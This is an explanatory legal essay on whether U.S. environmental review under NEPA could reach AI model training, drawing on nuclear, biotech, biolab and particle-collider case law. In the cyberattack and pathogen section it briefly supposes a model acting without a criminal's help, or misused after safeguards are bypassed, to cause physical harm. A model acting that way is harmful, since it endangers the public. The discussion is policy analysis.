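The agency would answer these four questions first, perhaps every year, and give its reasons for waiting, which a court would then check. The breeder program failed on all four. The commission complained that it would have to look into a crystal ball, but it had already used a published cost-benefit analysis that ran past the year 2000 to persuade Congress to pay for the program. Wright reasoned that if the commission could forecast the benefits well enough for that, it could also forecast the waste. It had already estimated that the country would have 600,000 cubic feet of high-level radioactive waste by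 2000.

*Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), published in the legal journal *Environmental Law Reporter*, called the ruling a landmark because it moved attention from individual projects to the earliest stages of an agency's planning. But the plaintiffs had not asked the court to stop the program, and it did not. The commission published a proposed final statement in December 1974, and its successor completed it a year later. Work on the breeder continued for years after the EIS was complete, until elected officials stopped it. President Carter tried to cancel the demonstration plant in 1977, mainly because plutonium can also be used in bombs, and Congress ended the plant's funding in 1983 after its cost had risen sharply.

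### Engineered bacteria

In 1982 two scientists at the University of California, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for permission to spray genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. They needed its approval because their university received NIH money for genetic research. The natural bacteria help frost form on leaves. The scientists hoped that their altered version, which did not, would displace the natural bacteria and protect the crops.

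NIH had banned such releases in 1976 and published an EIS with its new research rules. That EIS warned that an escaped organism might multiply, and that ending the experiments would not stop it from spreading. In 1978 NIH let its director make exceptions to the ban. Its advisory committee voted seven to five for the first version of the Berkeley proposal, which had six test sites. After the scientists cut the plan to one site, the committee approved it 19 to none. The minutes contain one sentence on whether the bacteria might spread, and a reviewer had copied it almost word for word from the scientists' application. It predicted that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but nobody considered what the survivors might do.

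The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with other groups. In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*, Wright (1985) upheld an order stopping the experiment until NIH wrote an adequate EA. The government argued that its only mistake was not labeling a document an EA, but Wright replied that the analysis itself was missing.

Wright was less strict about the program as a whole. The trial judge thought NIH was probably required to prepare an EIS in 1978, when it relaxed the ban. Wright disagreed. An agency must do its study at the "point of commitment", and NIH had not reached it, because releases were not yet imminent and NIH could still refuse each one. He also lifted the trial judge's injunction against other releases, since a careful review of each experiment might be enough. But NIH was about to receive a stream of applications to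 use a new technology with unknown effects, so it at least had to consider a programmatic review and explain its decision.

Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but warned that it would be a "national catastrophe" if lawsuits under NEPA crippled genetic engineering. The scientists on the committee had been unanimous, and Rifkin's group had raised no objection until it went to court. MacKinnon thought a programmatic review would give opponents another chance to delay the technology.

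The parties told the court that NIH's committee had begun drafting standards for releases, which the director had suggested in 1978. EPA soon took a larger role by treating the bacteria as a pesticide. Hogan (1986), in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, upheld an EPA permit for a private firm, Advanced Genetic Sciences, to run a similar test. Altered bacteria went onto fields in California in April 1987. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989), a judge ruled two years later that NIH did not have to update its old EIS, because newer developments had not raised the risks beyond those the agency had already studied. The lawsuit had delayed one experiment and improved the study of it, but had not led to a general review of the technology.

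### There must be a proposal

Wright's four questions did not last long as an enforceable test. In the early 1970s companies wanted to mine federal coal across the northern Great Plains, and the Sierra Club demanded one EIS for the whole region. The Interior Department had studied the region but had no plan for developing it. The D.C. Circuit thought the department might be "contemplating" such a plan, and used four factors much like those from the breeder case to decide when an EIS would be due. *NEPA Off the Top* (2011) notes that Wright wrote the coal opinion too.

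The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Justice Powell wrote that the statute requires an EIS when an agency makes a recommendation or report on a proposal, and "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors". A court therefore cannot make an agency start earlier. He added that, as a practical matter, nobody could know how much mining to study without a plan. Justices Marshall and Brennan dissented on whether courts could intervene earlier. They thought that if courts could step in only after an agency had made its basic decision, the agency would write the EIS to justify that decision.

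After *Kleppe*, agencies still had to review some programs as a whole. The government accepted that its new national coal-leasing program needed an EIS, and the Court agreed because the program was a coherent plan. The Court also held that an agency with several related proposals pending at once must study them together if their effects on a region would combine. Congress added programmatic reviews to NEPA's text in 2023.

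Two later rulings further narrowed the breeder decision. Wright had relied partly on the commission's annual budget requests, which he counted as proposals for legislation. The Supreme Court held in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979) that budget requests are not such proposals. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit found that the Department of Agriculture did not have to prepare a programmatic EIS for its research on larger, faster-growing farm animals. Choosing that research focus was not a proposal, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987).

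### The harm must come through the physical environment

The biggest obstacle to reviewing an AI model under NEPA is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refueling. When the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, a group of residents argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to study how the fear of another accident would affect their mental health.

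The justices unanimously disagreed. NEPA covers effects on the physical environment, and effects on people that result from changes to it. Justice Rehnquist required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a physical change and the harm. The restart would release warm water, fog and a little radiation, and the commission had studied all of these. The residents' distress would come from their perception of a risk, which he considered too far removed from any physical change.

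He illustrated the rule with a hypothetical in which the government set such strict hospital standards that many adequate hospitals closed and patients died for lack of care. NEPA would not require a study of those deaths, because they would not result from a change in the physical environment. This would be true even if a great many patients died, because "the gravity of harm does not change its character." He wrote that whether a technology's benefits justify its risks may be an important question, but that it should be settled mainly through politics.

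Dougherty (1983), who argued that health should have the highest priority under NEPA, accepted the result but thought the opinion left some questions open. One of them, in a footnote, is very important for AI. Rehnquist wrote that the harm an accident would do if it happened was "an entirely different case" from the harm done by worrying about it. The commission had already studied several possible accidents. So an agency cannot dismiss a possible disaster as a mere risk if the disaster itself would damage the physical environment. Separate case law addresses how likely the disaster must be.

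### The agency must be able to prevent it

The other limit concerns an agency's power. In 2001 President Bush announced that he would let Mexican trucks operate throughout the United States, ending a ban in place since 1982. Congress then barred the federal truck-safety agency from processing applications until it issued new safety rules. The agency studied only the exhaust from extra roadside inspections. Opponents argued that it had to study the exhaust from all the Mexican trucks, because none could come in without the rules.

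The Supreme Court sided with the agency in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). The law required the agency to register any trucking company that met the safety and insurance requirements. It could not turn a company away for polluting, so a study of the exhaust could not have changed its decision. Justice Thomas therefore wrote for the Court that an agency is not the legal cause of an effect that it has "no ability to prevent".

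An agency may have to study even less than these two cases suggest, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Seven County* that courts should defer to agencies' choices about indirect effects and separate projects.

### A cyberattack, a pathogen and lost jobs

None of these rulings concerned an AI model, so applying them to one requires inference, and a court could disagree. The answers below are based on the statute as it stood on 2 December 2026, before the president had acted on the permitting bill Congress sent him.

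Job loss is the easiest effect to rule out. If companies replace their accountants with a new model, the accountants lose their income because of a business decision, without any change to air, land or water. This closely resembles Rehnquist's hospital example. The result would be different for farm workers who lost their jobs because a data center had drained the local aquifer. A claim based on residents' anxiety about living near a dangerous AI system would fail for the same reason as the anxiety claim at Three Mile Island.

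Whether a cyberattack does the type of damage NEPA covers depends on its target. Stealing bank records doesn't change the physical environment, but attacking a sewage system can. In Queensland, Australia, in 2000, a disgruntled contractor used radio commands to release about 800,000 liters of raw sewage into parks and rivers. If a model helped somebody do this, the damage would be of a type NEPA covers, but the causal chain would be long: an agency approves a data center, a company trains a model there and releases it, a criminal gets past its safeguards, and the attack works. The criminal's choice is a serious problem for the plaintiff. Lower courts had already refused to count the risk of crime near a planned jail as an environmental effect, and Rehnquist cited those cases with approval. The plaintiff has a better argument if the model acts without a criminal's help, because the chain then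 has one fewer independent decision.

A pathogen spreading among people or animals is the strongest of the three, because it is a physical event in the environment, and the 1976 EIS on genetic research treated the escape of an organism as an environmental hazard. In the bacteria case, however, NIH was approving the release itself. A model that explains how to make a pathogen is several steps removed from a release, since somebody still has to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. The chain would be much shorter if an agency connected a model to a laboratory that makes organisms. The agency would then face an ordinary question about containment, like the one in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), as reported in the Environmental Law Reporter. The Army wanted to build an aerosol testing facility in Utah. The judge did not require an EIS for possible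 tests of genetically altered material there, but found the Army's EA on the building work inadequate.

### A private run on leased federal land

Suppose a company wants to train a frontier model at Paducah. The Energy Department can refuse to sign a lease, whereas the truck-safety agency had no choice. The department could also try to write conditions into the lease, such as safety tests before a large training run. The laws that let it lease old nuclear sites for economic development may or may not allow such a condition. If they don't, or if the department has already signed a lease without one, it has no power over the model, and under *Public Citizen* it probably doesn't have to review the model's effects.

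A plaintiff could borrow Wright's argument about the cost-benefit analysis. The department has justified the Paducah project partly by the need to win the AI race. If it counts the benefits of the models, it arguably should also consider the harm they could cause. This point about consistency is fair, but the department has published a slogan about the AI race, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had published detailed projections. Even if the department claimed every possible benefit of AI, it would have to study only the harms that reach the physical environment.

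The breeder ruling is a weaker precedent here than it first appears, because the government was developing that technology and utilities could not build breeder plants without it. At Paducah, the government is supplying land. A company that lost the lease could train much the same model elsewhere, so the technology does not depend on the lease. Under *Seven County*, the department could also treat what customers later do with a model as separate from the campus. A court would probably let the department limit its review to the site, its power supply and its water.

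### A run by a national laboratory

The case for review is strongest when the government trains the model. In a November 2025 executive order, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. He told the Energy Department to build a shared computing platform, train scientific models on federal data and connect them to AI agents and robotic laboratories. The department had 270 days to try to show that the platform worked on at least one scientific problem.

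A national laboratory that trains its own model is carrying out a federal action, and the department can stop it. That would still be true under President Trump's order, which told the department what to build but left it many choices about which models to train and how to contain them. The truck-safety agency, by contrast, had no choice about whether to register a qualified company.

The department's best defense, based on *Kleppe* and the farm-animal case, is to argue that a general push to use AI in science is a research priority and that there is no proposal to review. That argument would be convincing for the mission's broad aims, but much less so for a plan to train a particular model on a particular machine and attach it to a particular laboratory, which is as definite as the coal-leasing program was. The department's regulations have also long excluded data analysis and computer modeling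 from individual study. Whoever wrote them was surely thinking of ordinary simulations, but a laboratory could try to claim the same exclusion for a training run.

Wright's four questions would favor an early review here. AI is already in commercial use, tests of earlier models give some idea of what the next one might do, and the government is committing money and machines. People disagree about how severe the effects would be, but few would call them trivial. The department could use these questions to decide when to write a programmatic review, though since *Kleppe* a court cannot use them to require one before there is a proposal.

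Any NEPA review of a technology would still have to concern effects closely tied to the physical environment. An agency could plainly study the effects of a model designed to alter microbes and working with a robotic laboratory. It could also study those of a program to design new reactors, if the program is likely to lead utilities to build them, as in the breeder case. A general-purpose model that strangers might misuse is much harder to bring under review. Private companies are building similar models anyway, so the department could say that its own adds little to the danger.

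### A private run with no federal part

NEPA does not apply to a training run that needs no federal decision, however dangerous the model. If the building needed a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, NEPA still would not require the Corps to review the model, because the Corps has no authority over AI models and so could not prevent the harm they cause.

Voluntary cooperation would probably not change this. In the 1980s, private firms could voluntarily submit their genetic experiments to NIH for review, and the trial judge in the bacteria case refused to block NIH from approving those submissions because he doubted he had the power to. A company that lets a federal agency test its model, but can release it regardless of what the agency finds, is in a similar position.

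From 1978, NIH's rules also covered recombinant DNA experiments that it did not fund, if the institution took NIH money for other such research. NEPA binds only federal agencies, but Wright held that a court could stop the University of California because the university could not lawfully proceed without NIH's approval. An agency with the legal authority could attach a similar condition to its AI grants, requiring its approval for all of a recipient's large training runs.

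Congress could go further and require a federal license for every frontier training run. Issuing a license would be a federal action, and an agency that could refuse one on safety grounds would have the power the truck-safety agency lacked. The agency would then have to study a pathogen release if the link to the model was close enough. NEPA would still not require it to study lost jobs or stolen bank records, unless Congress wrote a broader definition of harm into the licensing law.

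## How has NEPA dealt with unlikely catastrophes?

NEPA requires agencies to study only "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it does not set a minimum probability. An agency asked to study a disaster that has never happened, such as the release of a pathogen designed with AI, must first decide whether the disaster is likely enough to require study.

Experts may not be able to supply a useful probability for an unlikely catastrophe. In 2000 a particle collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory, an Energy Department site on Long Island. Some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might turn the Earth into a small ball of very dense matter. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes the estimates of this risk. Four physicists who studied the danger for the laboratory concluded, under one set of assumptions, that the risk was below 1 in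 5,000, and later revised this limit to 1 in 50,000. Judge Richard Posner used 1 in 10 million per year in his own analysis. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the physicists gave upper limits and Posner gave a working estimate. But a range this wide is little help to an official who has to decide whether a risk is foreseeable.

### The worst-case rule

CEQ's 1978 regulations told agencies what to do when they did not know how harmful a project would be. If a missing fact was important to the decision, the agency had to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If it was, or if no known method could provide the fact, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk of going ahead without knowing. An agency that went ahead had to include a worst-case analysis in its EIS and indicate how likely the worst case was.

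Courts enforced the rule. In 1983, in a case about a plan to bring supertankers into Galveston Bay, Texas, a federal appeals court ordered the Army Corps of Engineers to study what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo there. The Corps had declined to do so because it considered the question too speculative. The Ninth Circuit told the Bureau of Land Management to analyze the possibility that the herbicides it sprayed on forests in the Northwest cause cancer, although nobody had established that they do.

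In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983) defended the rule, which CEQ had written while he was its general counsel. He said it applied only in rare but important cases and made experts pay attention to consequences that were improbable but not inconceivable. But when CEQ proposed a replacement, it said it was concerned (Council on Environmental Quality, 1985) that judges were using the rule to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", the principle that an agency need only study what would be useful to its decision.

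The replacement rule took effect on 27 May 1986. An agency still had to disclose that information was missing, and to obtain it if the cost was not exorbitant (Department of Energy, *CEQ Notice of Final Rulemaking*, 2018). If it could not obtain the information, it had to explain why the information mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects using generally accepted scientific methods. The rule still covered low-probability catastrophes, but the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) required the analysis of them to have credible scientific support and to avoid "pure conjecture".

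The 1978 rule required a worst-case analysis even when an agency simply didn't know whether a catastrophe could happen, while the 1986 rule required evidence that it could. CEQ had a good reason for the change, since an agency could always imagine something worse and so could never know when its analysis was finished. The new rule's weakness is that evidence about a new technology's dangers is scarcest when people are deciding whether to use it.

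The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses anyway. It reasoned that the 1978 rule had only written down what courts already required under NEPA, so CEQ could not abolish the duty by changing its regulations. *Worst Case Analysis* (O'Meara, 1989) describes the dispute as it stood just before the Supreme Court settled it in *Robertson*, the ski resort case. The Ninth Circuit had required a worst-case analysis of the resort's effect on mule deer. The justices found that courts had never required such an analysis before the 1978 rule, and they deferred to CEQ because it had explained its change of position. They accepted its view that the old rule distorted decisions by overemphasizing highly speculative harms.

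The 1986 wording on low-probability catastrophes remained in CEQ's regulations through several revisions until 2025. That February, a federal judge in North Dakota vacated the latest version of the regulations, in a decision that Earthjustice's *North Dakota Federal Judge Upends Key Environmental Regulations* criticized for reopening a question long considered settled. CEQ then withdrew all of its NEPA regulations. Agencies may keep the wording in their own procedures, but no government-wide rule now requires them to.

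The words "reasonably foreseeable" remain in the statute. The Energy Department's test of ordinary prudence could still cover an unlikely catastrophe, since prudent people insure their houses against fire even though most never burn down. But a department that wanted to leave a remote disaster out of its review could emphasize how unlikely it is, and after *Seven County* a court would probably defer to that choice.

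### Nuclear waste and the assumption of no release

The Supreme Court had shown similar deference in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), which grew out of the same dispute over nuclear waste as *Vermont Yankee*. To avoid arguing about waste in every reactor's license hearing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a table of environmental effects for its licensing boards to use. The commission assumed that once the government had sealed the waste in an underground repository, none of it would ever escape. No such repository existed, and some of the waste would stay dangerous for many thousands of years.

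The D.C. Circuit struck down the assumption because it prevented the licensing boards from considering the uncertainty. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice O'Connor wrote that the commission had considered the uncertainty and disclosed it publicly, so it did not have to do so again for each reactor. Other entries in the table probably overstated the harm. For example, the commission assumed that all the radioactive gases in the waste would escape before the repository was sealed. O'Connor also wrote that a court must be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

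This last point is a problem for anyone worried about a new technology, because it means courts are least willing to question an agency when the agency knows least. But the commission won after it had considered the danger, held public proceedings on its assumption, and admitted that the assumption could be wrong.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost a later case, *New York v. NRC* (2012), in which it had analyzed the risks less thoroughly. It had concluded that a permanent repository for used reactor fuel would be available when necessary, though none yet existed. The D.C. Circuit held that it also had to consider what would happen if the government never built one. The commission had also found that fires in the pools where reactors keep their used fuel were very unlikely. The court held that it had to examine the consequences of a fire as well as the probability, unless the probability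 was effectively zero. The commission stopped issuing final reactor licenses for about two years while it wrote a new EIS, which the court upheld in 2016.

*New York v. NRC* is the more useful precedent for a rare disaster, because a small chance of a very large harm can be a substantial expected loss. But it predates *Seven County*, and a court might now allow an agency to end its analysis sooner.

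### Terrorist attacks

After September 2001, opponents of nuclear plants argued that NEPA reviews should cover terrorist attacks. The company that runs the Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast wanted to store used fuel there in steel and concrete casks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider an attack on the casks in its NEPA review, and it gave four reasons:

- An attack was too far removed from the commission's own decision to approve the storage.
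- Nobody could calculate the probability, so an analysis would be meaningless.
- Studying an attack would amount to a worst-case analysis, which NEPA no longer required.
- A public process was the wrong place to discuss secret security information.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the commission's reasons for not considering attacks on nuclear plants. The court found that the commission could not reasonably call an attack remote and speculative while the government was spending heavily to prevent one. It also held that an agency that cannot calculate a probability can still describe the risk in words. The residents wanted the commission to give some consideration to attacks in general, not to analyze the worst imaginable one. The commission could also keep secrets out of the public part of the review.

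The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reached the opposite result in *New Jersey v. NRC* (2009). The state wanted the commission to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before renewing its license for 20 years. The court looked for the "reasonably close causal relationship" required by the Three Mile Island case and found none, because a terrorist's act and a failure by the agencies that protect American airspace would come between the license and the damage. It added that New Jersey would have lost anyway, because the commission had already found that sabotage would release no more radiation than a severe accident.

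The Supreme Court has not resolved the split, and for years the commission studied terrorism only at plants in the Ninth Circuit's territory. The Ninth Circuit's case concerned a new storage site, while the Third Circuit's concerned a reactor that had run since 1969. But the judges also disagreed about whether a deliberate crime breaks the chain of cause and effect. *Seven County* probably supports the Third Circuit's view that it does. The same reasoning might apply when a criminal misuses an AI model.

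The residents near Diablo Canyon gained little from their victory. The commission supplemented its environmental assessment, concluded that an attack would not have a significant effect, and withheld some of its analysis for security reasons. The Ninth Circuit upheld the commission's review in 2011.

### The laboratory at Livermore

The Diablo Canyon ruling also affected a biological laboratory. The Energy Department wanted to study dangerous microbes, including anthrax and plague, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, east of San Francisco. It prepared an environmental assessment and found in 2002 that the laboratory would have no significant impact. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group, sued, and in October 2006 the Ninth Circuit ordered the department to consider the risk of a terrorist attack.

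The department's revised EA covered an attack on the building, a theft by outsiders and a theft by an employee. The department concluded that an attack would release no more microbes than an accident it had already studied. It also concluded that the laboratory would add little to the danger of theft, because a terrorist could get the same microbes from other laboratories or from nature. The department opened the laboratory in January 2008, and the Ninth Circuit found the new analysis adequate in 2012.

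The argument about other sources is reasonable for anthrax, which occurs in soil. It would be much weaker for an organism that existed in only one laboratory. The department also wrote both versions of the analysis for a laboratory it wanted to open, and the court did not require an independent review of either.

### The laboratory in Boston

Independent experts had much more influence in Boston. In 2003 NIH awarded Boston University $128 million toward a laboratory to study diseases such as Ebola. The laboratory would be in a densely populated part of the city, and some of it would operate at biosafety level 4, the strictest level of containment. Residents had reason to doubt the university's assurances. In 2004 three of its researchers caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, in another laboratory, and the public did not learn of it until January 2005.

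The project needed an EIS from NIH and a separate review under state law. The reviewers chose anthrax for their worst-case scenario, although it does not normally spread from person to person. A state judge ruled in 2006 that Massachusetts should not have approved the review without a study of a contagious disease and of other sites. The state's highest court agreed in December 2007.

NIH had meanwhile done a second study and concluded that the city was as safe a location as the suburbs or the countryside. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the study. In November 2007 the council's committee reported that it was not "sound and credible". The committee said that NIH had not developed its worst-case scenarios properly, had paid too little attention to diseases that spread easily, and had not given enough information to compare the sites.

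NIH started again with a panel of outside advisers, and the council's committee commented on the plans and drafts. The final assessment, published in July 2012, covered 13 pathogens at the Boston site, a suburban site and a rural site. It modeled accidents such as a needle injury, a leaking centrifuge and an earthquake, and also considered deliberate acts. It found that the public's risk of infection was extremely low or "beyond reasonably foreseeable". SARS and the 1918 influenza virus had the most potential to spread widely.

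A federal judge upheld the assessment in 2013. The city approved the most dangerous research in December 2017, and work at level 4 began in 2018, about 15 years after the grant and ten years after the university finished the building. Because of the delay, the level 4 laboratories could not be used during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

The better study did not change the laboratory's location, but it finally gave residents an analysis of the diseases that worried them, and NIH could defend it in court. NIH could probably have saved several years by bringing in the outside experts before it wrote the first EIS. The council's criticism was easy for a judge to use, because a judge does not need to know virology to see that a study of contagious diseases should analyze at least one contagious disease.

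### The lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider

The most extreme NEPA case concerned the destruction of the Earth. CERN, a European intergovernmental organization, built and runs the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring of magnets beneath the French-Swiss border where physicists smash subatomic particles together. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who both claimed residence in Hawaii, asked a federal court there to stop the collider. They alleged that the collisions could end the world by creating a strangelet (a hypothetical particle), a small black hole into which the Earth would fall, or a magnetic monopole (also hypothetical) that would start a runaway reaction.

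Sancho and Wagner relied on NEPA because the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation had helped pay for the machine without writing an EIS. The government replied that the collider was safe and submitted a report by CERN's own safety group. Three physicists also filed a brief supporting the government. One of them, Frank Wilczek, was an author of the Brookhaven safety study.

Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. Her decision depended on whether the American contribution was a major federal action, which she assessed by looking at how much of the project the government had funded and how much control it had.

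The two agencies had contributed $531 million toward a construction cost of $5.84 billion, or just over 9 percent. In earlier cases, courts had found federal shares of 10 percent, 6 percent and 1.6 percent too small. Gillmor did not count money that the agencies had only budgeted for operating the collider.

The United States paid for a small part of the project and had even less control over it. Under a 1997 agreement, it helped build 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors. It could send only a nonvoting observer to CERN's governing council. Sancho and Wagner disputed this at the hearing but offered no written evidence. Gillmor also rejected their claim under Europe's precautionary principle because the principle was not part of American law.

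The judge wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed NEPA so that people could hold it in federal court. She quoted the Supreme Court's statement in the Three Mile Island case that policy disagreements belong in the political process.

The judge issued her order on 26 September 2008. CERN had switched on the collider earlier that month, and it had broken down after nine days (Legal Planet, *Can NEPA save the world?*, 2009). A victory for the plaintiffs would have had little practical effect, because no American court could easily make CERN stop. Even if the two agencies had violated NEPA, they would only have had to write an EIS.

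The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in August 2010, but for a different reason. It held that Wagner, who had brought the appeal, lacked standing because his claim that the experiments might have harmful consequences was a speculative fear and not a credible threat. The judges added that the United States did not control CERN, so the US government's failure to write an EIS would not cause the destruction of the Earth.

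An agency that ran its own collider could not rely on the part of the ruling about control, because NEPA plainly applies to a machine that the Energy Department builds and operates, like the one at Brookhaven. It could still rely on the part about a credible threat. Plaintiffs must show that a danger is credible before a court will hear their case, even though they want the agency to study the danger because nobody knows enough about it. A plaintiff who lives beside a planned laboratory can establish standing more easily, because she can point to ordinary harms such as noise or traffic.

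### Johnson's argument for judging the experts

Johnson thinks judges should not avoid these cases, because if they always do, no one can challenge scientists' agreement that their own experiments are safe. But if judges always stop the experiment to be safe, anyone could halt research too complicated for a layperson to understand. Johnson does not claim that the collider was likely to destroy the Earth and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped it.

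He looks beyond NEPA to a court's general power to forbid dangerous conduct. His best precedent is a 1946 case in which a railroad in Kentucky sued a coal company whose mining might cause a landslide onto the railroad's tracks. The trial judge refused to stop the mining because a slide was unlikely to hit a train. The appeals court reversed, saying that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

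Johnson then shows why the usual legal tools fail. A judge may have about ten days before a hearing on a temporary order, which is not enough time to learn particle physics. She would normally ask whether a scientific theory can be tested, but the only test that could prove the plaintiffs right would cause the disaster they are suing to prevent. She might ask whether most physicists accept the theory, but the plaintiffs claim that physicists have misjudged their own experiment.

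Cost-benefit analysis does no better, because the answer depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody can justify. Posner valued human extinction at about $500 trillion in present terms and put the chance of it at 1 in a million over the ten-year life of the Brookhaven collider, for an expected loss of $500 million. After adding the cost of the machine and subtracting a guess at its benefits, he found a net loss of $100 million. Johnson got a net gain of $1.1 billion by lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and raising the guess at the yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million.

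He therefore wants judges to examine the people and the process behind a safety claim. They would ask whether the underlying theory is new and changing, whether the scientific work may contain errors, whether groupthink or similar pressures may have affected the scientists, and whether the scientists have a stake in the result. A later article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (Johnson 2022), also lists fraud.

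On the stability of the theory, he traces how the case for the safety of colliders changed:

| Year | Why black holes were supposed to be no danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Colliders would be too weak to create them for the foreseeable future | In 2001 physicists showed that the new collider could create them if space has extra dimensions |
| 2003 | They would evaporate | In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN later stopped relying on it |
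| 2008 | They would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain stars | This was still CERN's argument when Johnson wrote in 2009 |

The argument about stars is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If these collisions created dangerous black holes, very dense stars called white dwarfs would have trapped the black holes and been destroyed from within. Johnson notes that CERN relied on observations of eight white dwarfs, five of them from a single paper. He sees the whole history as a reason for distrust. A more favorable reading is that CERN ended up with an argument that depends less on untested theory and more on observable stars.

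On errors, Johnson uses an argument by three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's estimate holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so the full probability of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the reasoning is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an expert puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the expert's reasoning is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the true risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the expert's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. But nobody knows how likely a disaster would be if the reasoning were wrong. A flaw in a proof that the Earth is safe does not make the Earth's destruction at all likely, so this calculation is better at showing that a tiny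 estimate deserves little trust than at producing a better one.

Johnson is most convincing on conflicts of interest. One study of the Brookhaven collider had four authors, three of whom planned to do experiments on it. Three CERN theorists wrote the other study. Only people with ties to CERN wrote the two main papers on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Johnson writes that there would be a scandal if a drug company relied on its own employees in this way.

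A serious weakness of Johnson's method is that it might stop nearly every project. In a small field, almost everyone who understands an experiment has some stake in it, and research at the frontier always rests on new theory. Johnson would let a judge stop a project on any one of his grounds, and he does not say how serious a conflict of interest must be. Because the possible harm is human extinction, a judge who took his questions seriously could find it hard ever to rule against a plaintiff.

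Under *Baltimore Gas*, judges should defer to agencies most at the frontiers of science, but Johnson (2016) argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that they should stop deferring when an agency's own experiment could cause a catastrophe. He notes that federal regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet by his later account of the figures, the Brookhaven collider started up after a model had put the upper limit on the risk of destroying the Earth at 1 in 10,000. A risk of that size would be equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. Comparing the two risks is somewhat unfair because the collider figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, but an agency that wants to run an experiment clearly has a reason to accept more risk than the public would.

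### Who checks the analysis

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist whom nobody had appointed to check the Brookhaven studies, found their worst mistakes. The CERN theorists had written that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. The laboratory's four physicists took this to mean that the risk was 100 million times lower than it needed to be. Kent noticed that by this reasoning a machine would count as safe even if it would probably destroy the Earth within five years. The four physicists corrected their paper, thanked him, and withdrew their judgment about how much risk was acceptable. The laboratory had been ready to use the earlier version to reassure the public.

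Kent later proposed that governments agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone designs a dangerous experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment research its risks well in advance. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested using two teams, one to assess the danger as objectively as possible and another to try to prove that the experiment is unsafe. CERN's physicists did their main work on black holes in the last months before the collider started, when finding a danger would have been extremely expensive.

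The space program comes closer to what Kent and Calogero wanted. NASA's Cassini probe to Saturn, launched in 1997, carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium fuel and flew past the Earth on its way. In its NEPA review, NASA estimated that the probe had less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the atmosphere during that flyby, and that about 120 people would die of cancer over 50 years if it did. Critics feared thousands or even millions of deaths. A federal judge in Hawaii refused to stop the launch. But NASA also needed permission from the White House, after a panel of experts from several agencies had reviewed the safety analysis.

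That panel was set up under the government's rules for launching nuclear material. NEPA itself only requires an agency to ask expert federal agencies for comments, and the agency can reject them. In Boston, the National Research Council examined the second study only because Massachusetts asked it to.

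## What have earlier proposals for AI impact statements taken from NEPA?

NEPA applies to a private technology company's project only when a federal agency has a decision to make about it. Legal scholars who wanted similar reviews of data and software therefore proposed new laws that copied parts of NEPA's procedure. Their work led to the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how software that makes or guides decisions about people might harm them. Canada, the United States and the European Union have since adopted versions of it, but none combines a public draft, a comment period and a right to sue, as NEPA did for most of its history.

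### Surveillance as pollution

A factory that pollutes a river imposes a cost on the people downstream. Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, argued that companies and governments impose a similar cost on the people they track in public. He proposed that anyone planning surveillance on a large scale should first publish a "privacy impact notice", explaining what personal data the project would collect and how it would affect privacy. (He preferred "notice" to "statement" because of the plural acronym.)

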